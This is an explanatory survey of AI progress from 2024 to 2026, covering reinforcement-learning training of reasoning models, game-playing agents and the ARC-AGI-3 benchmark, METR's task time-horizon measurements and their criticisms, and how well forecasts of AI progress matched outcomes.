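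Robots may not spread as quickly as chatbots did. A chatbot that is right nine times in ten is already useful because the reader can easily correct a bad paragraph, but the owner of a robot that drops one plate in ten can't fix the problem by asking again. Robots also have to be built, charged and repaired. Figure's humanoid costs about $130,000, and the best four-legged robots run for about two hours on a battery. Poor reliability and hardware limits seem likely to hold robots back for longer than a shortage of data, because companies can buy data.

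Robots are further behind at assembly than at housework. Rivière and Denain put flat-pack furniture at an early research stage, because in the best demonstration they found, a robot held the planks while a person drove all the screws. The harder Metaculus question requires assembling a model car, so its date could depend more on robot hands than on language models.

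## 2024 to 2026: Language models trained to act, and how they do in unfamiliar games

Unlike robots, which had too few recordings to learn from, language models had plenty of text, but most of it shows finished work. A textbook prints the proof that worked and leaves out the failed attempts, so a model trained only to predict text gets few examples of people noticing a mistake and starting again.

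From 2024, developers dealt with this by bringing back reinforcement learning. They give a language model problems whose answers a program can check, let it attempt each one many times, and make the text of successful attempts more likely. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first well-known model trained this way, but OpenAI published little about its method. The Chinese company DeepSeek described its own in detail in January 2025.

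### One training step of DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek began with a language model that had learned only to predict text. In training, the model writes 16 attempts at each problem, such as a competition mathematics question with a known answer. The attempts differ because the model picks its tokens partly at random. Simple rules then set the reward by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running the model's code, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains. The model also gets some reward for using the required format.

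The method is called group relative policy optimisation, because it judges each attempt against the others in its group. If attempt *i* earned reward *rᵢ*, its advantage is

*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one attempt had been right, its advantage would have been 3.87, so a rare success counts for more. Training then adjusts the network's connections to increase the average, over every token in every attempt, of

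*Aᵢ* × (new probability of the token / old probability of the token)

Training makes tokens from correct attempts more likely and tokens from incorrect ones less likely. A cap on the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one, and a penalty for drifting too far from an earlier version of the network, keep the changes small.

Every token in a correct attempt gets the same credit, even those in mistakes that the model later corrected. This method is crude, but over many attempts, useful habits get more credit because they appear more often in correct ones. DeepSeek's model began to write longer reasoning and recheck its steps, although it was shown no examples of this during the reinforcement learning.

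If all 16 attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. DQN had the same difficulty with Montezuma's Revenge, because it started with random connections and could learn only games in which random play scores some points. DeepSeek's model started with what it had learned from text, and could already solve about 16% of the problems in a hard American school contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A random guess would be right one time in a thousand. After about five million attempts, roughly the number of games AlphaGo Zero played in three days, the model solved 78%.

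The output of this first version, R1-Zero, mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company made a more usable model. The company first trained the model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, then alternated between reinforcement learning and supervised training on a selection of the model's own answers. A later stage added rewards for answers people would prefer, to cover requests whose answers no program can check.

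The same update can train a model to act. Some of the tokens it writes are commands, to run a program or press a button, for example, and the result is added to its text before it continues. The reward may come only at the end, for instance if the finished code passes its tests. Developers therefore don't need the running score or perfect simulator that the game-playing programs needed. They still need a reliable way to judge the result, which is easier to find in programming than in, say, management.

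### Diamonds in Minecraft

Agents that learned games from scratch were improving too. In Minecraft, a building game whose world is different every time, a player who wants a diamond has to cut wood, make a wooden pickaxe, mine stone, make a stone pickaxe, find and smelt iron, make an iron pickaxe and dig deep. Random play almost never gets far in this sequence. DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, was the first program to collect a diamond from scratch, without recordings of human players. Their preprint, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), reports that DreamerV3 used the same settings on more than 150 other tasks.

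Like MuZero, DreamerV3 learns to predict the results of its actions, but it uses this world model for practice instead of search. It generates short sequences of play with the model and trains its policy on them, so it learns more from each real step. It still needed up to 100 million steps to find a diamond in Minecraft, or about 58 days of play at normal speed, compared with around half an hour for an experienced player.

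It also had more help than "without human data" suggests. To guide it, the researchers gave it a point for each of twelve items on the way to the diamond. They also made blocks break faster, because an untrained agent pressing buttons at random seldom holds the right button down long enough to break one.

Its successor, Dreamer 4, learned from recordings of people playing and then practised entirely inside its own world model. According to *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), it made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of episodes and an iron one in 29%, but found diamonds in only 0.7%.

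### Pokémon with a head start

Language models start a game like Pokémon with a great deal of knowledge about it, because people have written thousands of guides. The early Pokémon games take a person about 30 hours and require exploration, planning and a long series of battles. The games wait for each input, which suits a model that may take a minute to choose a button.

In February 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet won three of the eight badges in Pokémon Red. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished the companion game, Pokémon Blue, that May after 813 hours, and its second run took about half as long. OpenAI's o3 finished Pokémon Red in 18,184 steps, each of which could include several button presses, and GPT-5 finished it in 6,470.

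These models all depended on a harness, the software that shows a model the game, stores its notes and carries out its choices. Gemini's harness read the map from the game's memory and showed the model which squares it could walk on. It also let the model use separate copies of Gemini to plan routes and solve puzzles, so the person who wrote the harness deserves some of the credit for finishing. Newer models have needed less help. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed, a 2004 remake, with a harness that gave it only the screen image.

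Knowing the guides could also mislead a model. Gemini spent many hours looking for a cup of tea to give to a guard, but the tea exists only in the remake, not in the game it was playing.

Finishing Pokémon is evidence that a model can pursue a goal over thousands of steps, but it is little evidence that the model can learn a game absent from its training data. Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after GPT-5.6 Sol's training data ended, is a somewhat better test. OpenAI cites a demonstration by Ethan Mollick, a business professor, in which the model won one of the game's randomised daily challenges. But the model's training data presumably included plenty about the first Slay the Spire.

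### SIMA 2 in games left out of its training

A more controlled test is to train an agent on some games and try it on others. *SIMA 2* (Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues, 2025) describes a DeepMind agent tested this way in three-dimensional video games. The agent, which is built around a Gemini model, receives the same screen image as a human player and uses a virtual keyboard and mouse. It learned partly from recordings of people following instructions such as "chop down the tree".

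SIMA 2 completed about twice as many tasks as the first SIMA, which lacked Gemini's knowledge and reasoning. DeepMind also tested SIMA 2 in games it had not trained on, including ASKA, a game about building a Viking settlement. It did better in these than the first SIMA, which mostly failed, but much worse than in the games it had trained on. As with robots, understanding an instruction seems to transfer more easily than the fine control needed to carry it out.

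SIMA 2 could then improve in a new game without recordings of human play. One Gemini model proposed tasks, another scored the attempts, and the agent trained on its experience. This could extend reinforcement learning to tasks with no exact way to check success, though the agent would also learn from the scoring model's mistakes.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, released in March 2026. Its designers tried to remove the advantage of having read guides to a game. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures, and nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, click on a cell, or both. Early levels teach a game's basic mechanics, and later levels combine them.

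The foundation paid members of the public to play. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level the first time they saw it. So the claim in the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), that humans can solve 100% of the games doesn't mean that a typical person can.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. *VISTA* (2026), a paper about a harness for these games, gives the formula in the official scoring program:

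level score = min(1.15, (*h* / *a*)²)

Here *a* is the number of actions the AI took and *h* is roughly the median number among the people who completed the level. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. In a six-level game, an AI that finished only the first three levels, matching the human baseline on each, would score 6/21, or 29%.

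The leading models did very badly at launch. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, which is what a model would get if it finished only the easy first level, at human pace, in about one six-level game in ten. GPT-5.4 scored 0.2%. These are the scores since then on the set of 55 private games that the foundation uses to test companies' models:

| Model | Date (2026) | Standard harness | With the provider's own memory settings |
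|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | | 99.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The newest standard scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. ARC Prize doesn't name the setup for the higher scores, but those for Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon were presumably also obtained with the providers' settings, since they are listed beside results that were.

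In July, Alberto wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that the 7.8% score was both scandalously low and scandalously high. He added that if the trend on the chart continued, scores would be near the test's ceiling by the end of the year, but they reached it within two months.

### Did the models improve, or did the test?

The standard harness lets a model keep the notes it chooses to write, but discards its private reasoning after every action, so OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game afresh on each turn. The harness also drops the oldest moves when the record gets too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the model's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

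GPT-6 Astra gained even more from such settings. It scored 96.7% with them and no extra reasoning, compared with 62.7% without them at maximum reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from a different setup. The fair comparison is between 62.7% and 7.8%.

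The higher scores still seem a reasonable measure of what the models can do. People remember their earlier thoughts as they play these games, so a test that erases a model's thoughts makes the comparison less fair. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes Chollet as accepting general-purpose settings that were not developed for the test and are available to any customer. He rejects harnesses with built-in knowledge of the games. The foundation had seen the problem with such harnesses in its early trials, when a custom one raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another.

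The launch scores probably understated the models' ability. *DiG-bench* (2026) rebuilt five of the public games using short strings of text instead of coloured grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4% on the private set, completed every level of all five. The copies could not reproduce the spatial part of the puzzles exactly, and the public games are easier than the private ones. Even so, completing the text versions required working out hidden rules, which the model evidently can do.

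But changes to the setup can't explain everything. Under the standard harness, Anthropic's best score went from 0.5% to 81.2% in eight months.

### Fewer moves than people

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, with OpenAI's settings and maximum reasoning, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Astra kept notes in its own shorthand, recording where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. Once a model understood a game, it usually played about as efficiently as people do, although ARC Prize had expected even a successful AI to need much more exploration than a person.

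OpenAI estimated from the foundation's records that the average human tester scored 48%. The average was that low because people who gave up on a level scored nothing for it and slower players scored less than 100%. A model that scores 100% is therefore well above a typical person, and GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% was not far below the human average.

Counting actions also leaves out the thinking between them. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while the testers cost about $13 a game before bonuses. The models now need very little experience, but their computation is still expensive.

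That is nearly the reverse of the complaint about DQN, which needed almost 500 times as much practice as a human tester:

| | DQN, AlphaZero and DreamerV3 | Language-model agents in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge at the start | None, except that AlphaZero had the rules | A large share of published writing |
| Practice in a new game | Weeks of play, or millions of games | Often none before the first attempt |
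| Breadth | Usually one game per trained network | Many games, as well as mathematics and code |
| Peak skill | Beyond the world champion at chess, shogi and Go | Better than the median first-time player at short puzzles |

The language model's small number of moves doesn't show that it would learn faster than a person from the same starting point, because it begins with more reading behind it than any person could do. With DQN, the human players had the advantage in prior experience. But for judging what a system can do in an unfamiliar setting, whether its knowledge helps matters more than where that knowledge came from. The older agents are still the better guide to how far practice can take a single skill, since one of them was tested against Lee Sedol, a much higher standard than ten members of the public.

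### What a new game can and can't show

A model may fail at a new game because it misreads the picture, forgets its plan or can't work out the rules, so a failure is hard to interpret. Anyone who took the scores below 1% in March as a measure of reasoning would have been badly wrong by September. A low score is stronger evidence that the model lacks an ability if the score stays low after people have tried other ways of presenting the game and giving the model a memory.

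Success is harder to explain away. The one serious alternative explanation is that companies trained their models on thousands of computer-generated games in the same style. The foundation suspects that something like this happened with its earlier, static puzzles, after Gemini 3 Deep Think used their colour code without being told it. It deliberately made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 different from the public ones, which makes such preparation less effective but doesn't prevent it. A contest for systems that run offline also shows how much preparation can achieve. Tufa Labs won a preview in 2025 with 12.58%, using a small network that learned which actions would change the screen. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the full contest in 2026 with 72.56%.

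Whether the companies trained on close imitations of the games matters for a larger claim in the foundation's paper, that AI reasoning works only where a model has enough knowledge of the subject and an exact way to check its answers during training. The games were designed to require no special knowledge so that they would expose that limit. If the companies didn't train on imitations, the scores since September are good evidence that AI reasoning is less limited than the foundation thought in the spring. If they did, the models may have learned this type of game, which is still broader than learning one game.

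Neither reading would amount to general capability. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and says that Astra's result doesn't establish it. The foundation's games always respond to the same action in the same way, and each level has a definite end. Office work often has neither property, since colleagues change their minds and it may be unclear when a report is good enough. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including those two, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

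## 2025 and 2026: How long a task an AI agent can finish

A pass-or-fail standard like the one Hong used can't distinguish a model that does an hour of an employee's work unaided from one that does a minute of it. The evaluation group METR tries to measure that difference. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which announced METR's method, noted that models at the time couldn't reliably do even a remote assistant's work. It suggested that they could mostly do the individual steps but had trouble stringing many together. If so, a task's length should be a good guide to whether a model can finish it.

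A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so one with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in well under an hour. The horizon is therefore not a measure of how long an agent can work by itself, though people often read it that way.

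### Timing people, then testing models

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the announcement, uses 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security. Sixty-six take a person 30 seconds or less, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 take between a minute and about 30 hours. For example, fixing a bug in the input to a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56. The last seven are eight-hour research problems in machine learning. A program scores every answer.

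Professionals with an average of about five years' experience made more than 800 timed attempts at the tasks, totalling 2,529 hours. METR defined the length of each task as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. For example, if one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the length is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours. METR's researchers estimated the length of tasks for which they had no usable time.

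Each model then attempted each task about eight times, with tools for running programs. METR fitted a curve to each model's success rates, which in a slightly rearranged form is

success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

Here *t* is how long the task takes people. The program fits *h* and β separately to each model's results. When *t* equals *h*, the success rate is 1/2, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The value of β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

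### Reading a point off the curve

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR estimates the model's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%. These figures imply a β of about 0.58. For a one-hour task, (60/289)^0.58 is 0.40, so the curve gives a success rate of 1/1.40, or 71%. For an eight-hour task, it gives 43%.

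Extending the same curve to 99% success gives a horizon of six or seven seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

The 80% horizons in the original study were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explores one possible explanation, that errors compound over a long task. If the risk of failure were the same in every minute of a task, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. The measured gap is wider, probably because tasks of the same length differ a lot in how well they suit a model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on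 the rest. A user who has learned which tasks a model can do may therefore be able to rely on it for much longer tasks than its 80% horizon suggests.

### From one hour to 27

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 7 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
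| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Best public models, on new tasks | By November 2026 | Up to 27 hours | |

In March 2025 Kwa and colleagues estimated that the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of around 50 minutes, and found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The current version of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), gives a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. It also reports that o3, a later OpenAI model, was above the trend.

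In January 2026 METR enlarged the set to 228 tasks, more than doubled the number that take eight hours or longer, and moved to new testing software. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but for models released since 2023 it fell from 165 days to 131, because GPT-4 did worse on the new set and GPT-5 did better. For models released since 2024, it was 89 days.

By May 2026 the strongest models were solving so many of the longest tasks that METR called any time-horizon measurement above 16 hours unreliable. METR's 20 November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), therefore used new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on these tasks, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

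At one doubling every seven months, one hour in March 2025 would become about seven hours (2^(20/7)) in November 2026. The reported figure, 27 hours, is almost four times that. The faster trend estimated in January, one doubling every 131 days, would have given about 25 hours, which is very close. But the one-hour and 27-hour figures come from different sets of tasks, and the January revision had already shown that changing the tasks can change the trend. The 3.6-month doubling time also doesn't show that progress sped up during 2026, because METR's January estimate for models since 2024 was already shorter, at about 2.9 months.

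### A score that depends on a few tasks

The weakest part of the measurement is the timing of long tasks. In the January set, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of all the tasks had no valid human timing. METR (2026) compared estimated task lengths with human timings where it had both, and concluded that 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. These errors don't cancel out at the top of the range, because the longest estimates tend to be too high. One rough correction would reduce the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but METR couldn't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

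Better timings are expensive. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so a single attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000. Many experienced programmers would have to leave their jobs to spend that long on a task.

*How to game the METR plot* makes a related criticism of the original set. It counts only six tasks that are two to four hours long, most of them from computer-security contests, and suggests that a company could raise its model's horizon by training on such contests. METR has checked whether the roughly 15% of its tasks that are public give models an unfair advantage. Leaving them out made little difference for most models, but cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over seven. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them, and METR thinks the model is very good at that kind of problem.

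The shape of the fitted curve can also distort the estimate. When METR replaced Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. A few careless mistakes on easy tasks make the curve shallower, which raises the success rate it predicts on long tasks. The 80% horizon rose, as it should when a model does better, nearly doubling to over two hours.

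Nguyen and Fithian allowed for a curved relation between how long a task takes humans and how hard it is for AI, and found that difficulty barely rises between two and 30 minutes. Progressing from three-minute tasks to 30-minute ones is therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute tasks to five-hour ones, though both are tenfold increases. This makes the progress from GPT-4 in 2023 to the first reasoning models in late 2024, from about four minutes to 40, less impressive than it looks on METR's chart. It matters little for the increase since March 2025, which began above the range where difficulty barely rises.

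METR's main reply to these criticisms is that the trend is more reliable than any single value. If the tasks are easy for their length, every model's horizon is overestimated, but the doubling time barely changes. This is a good defence of comparisons within one set of tasks, but it is weaker for the jump to 27 hours, because the newest models took a test that the March 2025 models had not.

### Tidy tasks and a 50% bar

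In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that even a perfectly measured horizon would give us almost no information about whether AI will replace office workers. He thinks METR's human testers are too few and too much like its own staff. He also emphasises several differences between the test tasks and real work that METR had already listed. A program scores every answer, which excludes tasks that need much judgement. The agent doesn't have to cooperate or compete with anyone, rarely has to conserve a limited resource, and is seldom punished for a mistake.

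Kwa and colleagues had tested part of this objection by rating their longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks than on less messy ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. Messy work may therefore follow the same trend from a lower starting point, at least within the range of messiness in METR's automatically scored tasks. When METR later had people judge agents' work as a whole instead of scoring it with a program, agents succeeded substantially less often.

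The November report extended the test to work that needs more judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a task in which models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score, though it is harder to say how fast. Witkin seems right that a model's horizon doesn't mean it can do any office task of that length. But he goes too far in claiming that we can learn almost nothing from it, because checkable programming tasks are a large part of some people's jobs.

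Critics including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has long criticized language models, object to the 50% success threshold because few people would keep an employee who failed half their assignments. However, the people METR hired succeeded in only 286 of their 558 attempts at the longer tasks, or 51%. Requiring 80% success shortens the horizons but does not change the trend, since the original study found that the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days.

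Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* criticized people in 2025 for taking the study to confirm that AGI, meaning AI that could replace most workers or at least most remote ones, was five years away. METR agrees that such readings are mistaken. It compares its human times to those of a new employee or freelancer with no knowledge of the project, and says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate every job.

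### Sixteen minutes at OpenAI, nine at Google

In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI and Google published data on how often agents succeed at work that their own staff give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from November, covers tasks in AI research:

| Estimated human working time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

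The success rates and task lengths are both estimates, so this is not METR's experiment repeated on real work instead of test problems.

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compared these data with METR's measure. He found that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He calculates that METR's trend implies tasks 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's at the same success rate. He concludes that AI is far less capable in real work than METR's chart suggests, and that the gap is growing every month.

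He derived his METR figures from the Epoch Capabilities Index, not from measurements of the same models, using a rule of thumb that five more points on the index double the 80% horizon. A horizon 33 times OpenAI's 16 minutes is almost nine hours, but the last measured value he cites is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. Using that value would reduce the gap from 33 times to about 15, although it would compare a model from the spring with data from the autumn.

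OpenAI's figure, by contrast, seems about right. If we treat the two length bands as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, a curve of METR's form through the October results gives an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes and a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 15 minutes. The 80% figure is rougher because it relies on extending the curve to tasks much shorter than those in either band.

### What could explain the gap

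Much of the difference probably comes from whose working time is counted. METR once gave problems from its own software to outside contractors, who took five to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers. The agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times, not the maintainers'. An OpenAI researcher estimating a task's length is presumably thinking of somebody who knows the company's code. Dividing METR's 27 hours by five to 18 gives 1.5 to 5.4 hours, a range that includes OpenAI's 50% horizon of about 2 hours 15 minutes.

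So at 50% success, expert knowledge could explain the whole gap. The factor for expert knowledge comes from a small set of problems at one organisation, so it may be different at OpenAI. At 80% success, dividing Naam's factor of 33 in the same way leaves a gap of two to seven times.

Unclear requests could account for a good part of that remainder. A researcher may ask for something ambiguous or impossible, or the agent's tools may break, whereas METR tries to remove such problems from its tasks. If one request in ten were hopeless for these reasons, an agent would have to succeed at 89% of the others to succeed 80% of the time overall. On the curve for Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon would then fall by about 70%, from 27 minutes to about eight, while the 50% horizon would fall by only about a third, from 4 hours 49 minutes to about 3 hours 15 minutes.

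Naam had already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear requests and faulty tools, and he says the adjustment doesn't change his conclusions much. Even after it, real requests may be messier than METR's tasks in ways that an agent should be able to handle. An agent that always needs perfect instructions is less useful than one that works out what the user meant, so it would be wrong to remove every failure caused by a messy request from the comparison.

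The average success rate also depends on the mix of tasks. At OpenAI, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve its models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports success rates of 69% for communication tasks and 43% for building research infrastructure. If researchers shifted a fifth of all their requests from writing serving code to monitoring, the average would rise by about 11 percentage points even if the agents didn't improve. OpenAI warns that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the rise since March, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). Such changes could also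 hide some of the agents' improvement, if researchers who trust them more give them harder problems.

The agents are still helpful at their present success rates. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at the prices customers pay. Researchers said they would give up a median of 30% of their team's computing power to keep the agents for three months. But they have to check the results closely, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of correcting.

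### Whether the gap is growing

Fitting the same kind of curve to OpenAI's March figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes. By October, the 50% horizon was 2.6 times as long, doubling about every five months, but the 80% horizon was only 1.3 times as long. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, a horizon would almost quadruple over those seven months.

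Naam is therefore probably right that the gap widened at 80% success, the threshold he uses, but it widened much less at 50%. A fixed share of hopeless requests would not explain the difference, because it would shorten the 80% horizon by the same factor in both months. The share may have grown, perhaps because researchers began to delegate vaguer work, or agents may have improved less at avoiding mistakes on short tasks than at finishing long ones. The second possibility would be a problem for anyone who wants to leave agents unsupervised, and METR's tasks might not reveal it because they include so few of the small confusions that come up in office work.

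Google has published a chart for only one period, so its data can't show a trend. OpenAI could test the explanations more directly by timing its researchers on a random sample of the requests they would normally give to an agent. Colleagues could mark which of those requests were clear enough for a person to complete.

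## 2025 and 2026: Recent forecasts compared with what happened

Since late 2024, forecasters have tried to predict METR's time horizons, test scores, AI companies' revenue and the amount of work people do with AI. Enough of these forecasts can now be checked to compare the people who made them, which Todd (2026) did for the 18 months to October 2026 in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He concluded that almost everyone underestimated how fast AI would improve, especially superforecasters and the general public. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

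Much of his evidence comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. The institute regularly surveys more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The table also includes *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast progress that a small group of forecasters published in April 2025. Annualised revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by 12.

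| Who made the forecast | What they expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| General public | A top score well below 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competition programming, at the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Superforecasters | $90 billion in annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic together at the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics by about 2054 | It did so in September 2026 |
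| *AI 2027* authors | 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| | $38 billion in annualised revenue for the largest AI company in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| Elon Musk, December 2024 | AI "increasingly likely" to surpass any single person's intelligence by the end of 2025 | It did not |

The groups answered different questions, so the table can't rank them. It does show that the errors went both ways.

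### Good guesses about 2025, except for revenue

In late 2024 the AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, asked people to predict how things would stand at the end of 2025. It recruited most of its 421 forecasters through X and its own newsletter, and they were far from typical. Half expected that by 2030 unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

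| Measure | Level given in the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 = a strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer-security contest problems) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a desktop computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics with checkable answers) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
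| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters were nearly exact on two of the five tests, too low on two and too high on one. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24%, so some forecasters could take that result into account. Many respondents thought companies would avoid publishing Cybench scores that showed how well their models could hack.

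The forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of its models' biological, chemical and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did. Many had argued, probably correctly, that models wouldn't invent a new kind of threat. But OpenAI's definition of high risk also covered helping a person with basic training to make a known one.

Revenue was the largest miss. The $4.7 billion starting figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, while the true figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, so the old figure explains about 40% of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was about 4.8-fold.

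Ajeya Cotra, whose biological anchors report had forecast transformative AI around 2052, came third in the survey, but she overestimated almost every test score except FrontierMath and underestimated revenue, which she expected to be $17 billion. She noted that the usual complaint is the opposite, that people underestimate test scores and overestimate how useful AI will be.

### *AI 2027* at about two-thirds speed

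In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project compares its AI 2027 scenario with events up to the end of 2025. It estimates that progress on the things it could measure ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a development predicted to take a year would take about 18 months.

The 65% depends on how they averaged. Seven of their 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, so they averaged within each category first to stop those seven from dominating. A plain average of the 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%. Progress on time horizons ran at either 104% or 66% of the predicted pace, because their original graph contained an error.

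OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion, slightly ahead of the scenario's $18 billion. Software test scores and the speed-up that AI gave to AI research were both behind the scenario. The research gap arose mostly because the authors lowered their estimate of how much AI had been helping researchers in early 2025. During 2025 they moved their own expected dates later.

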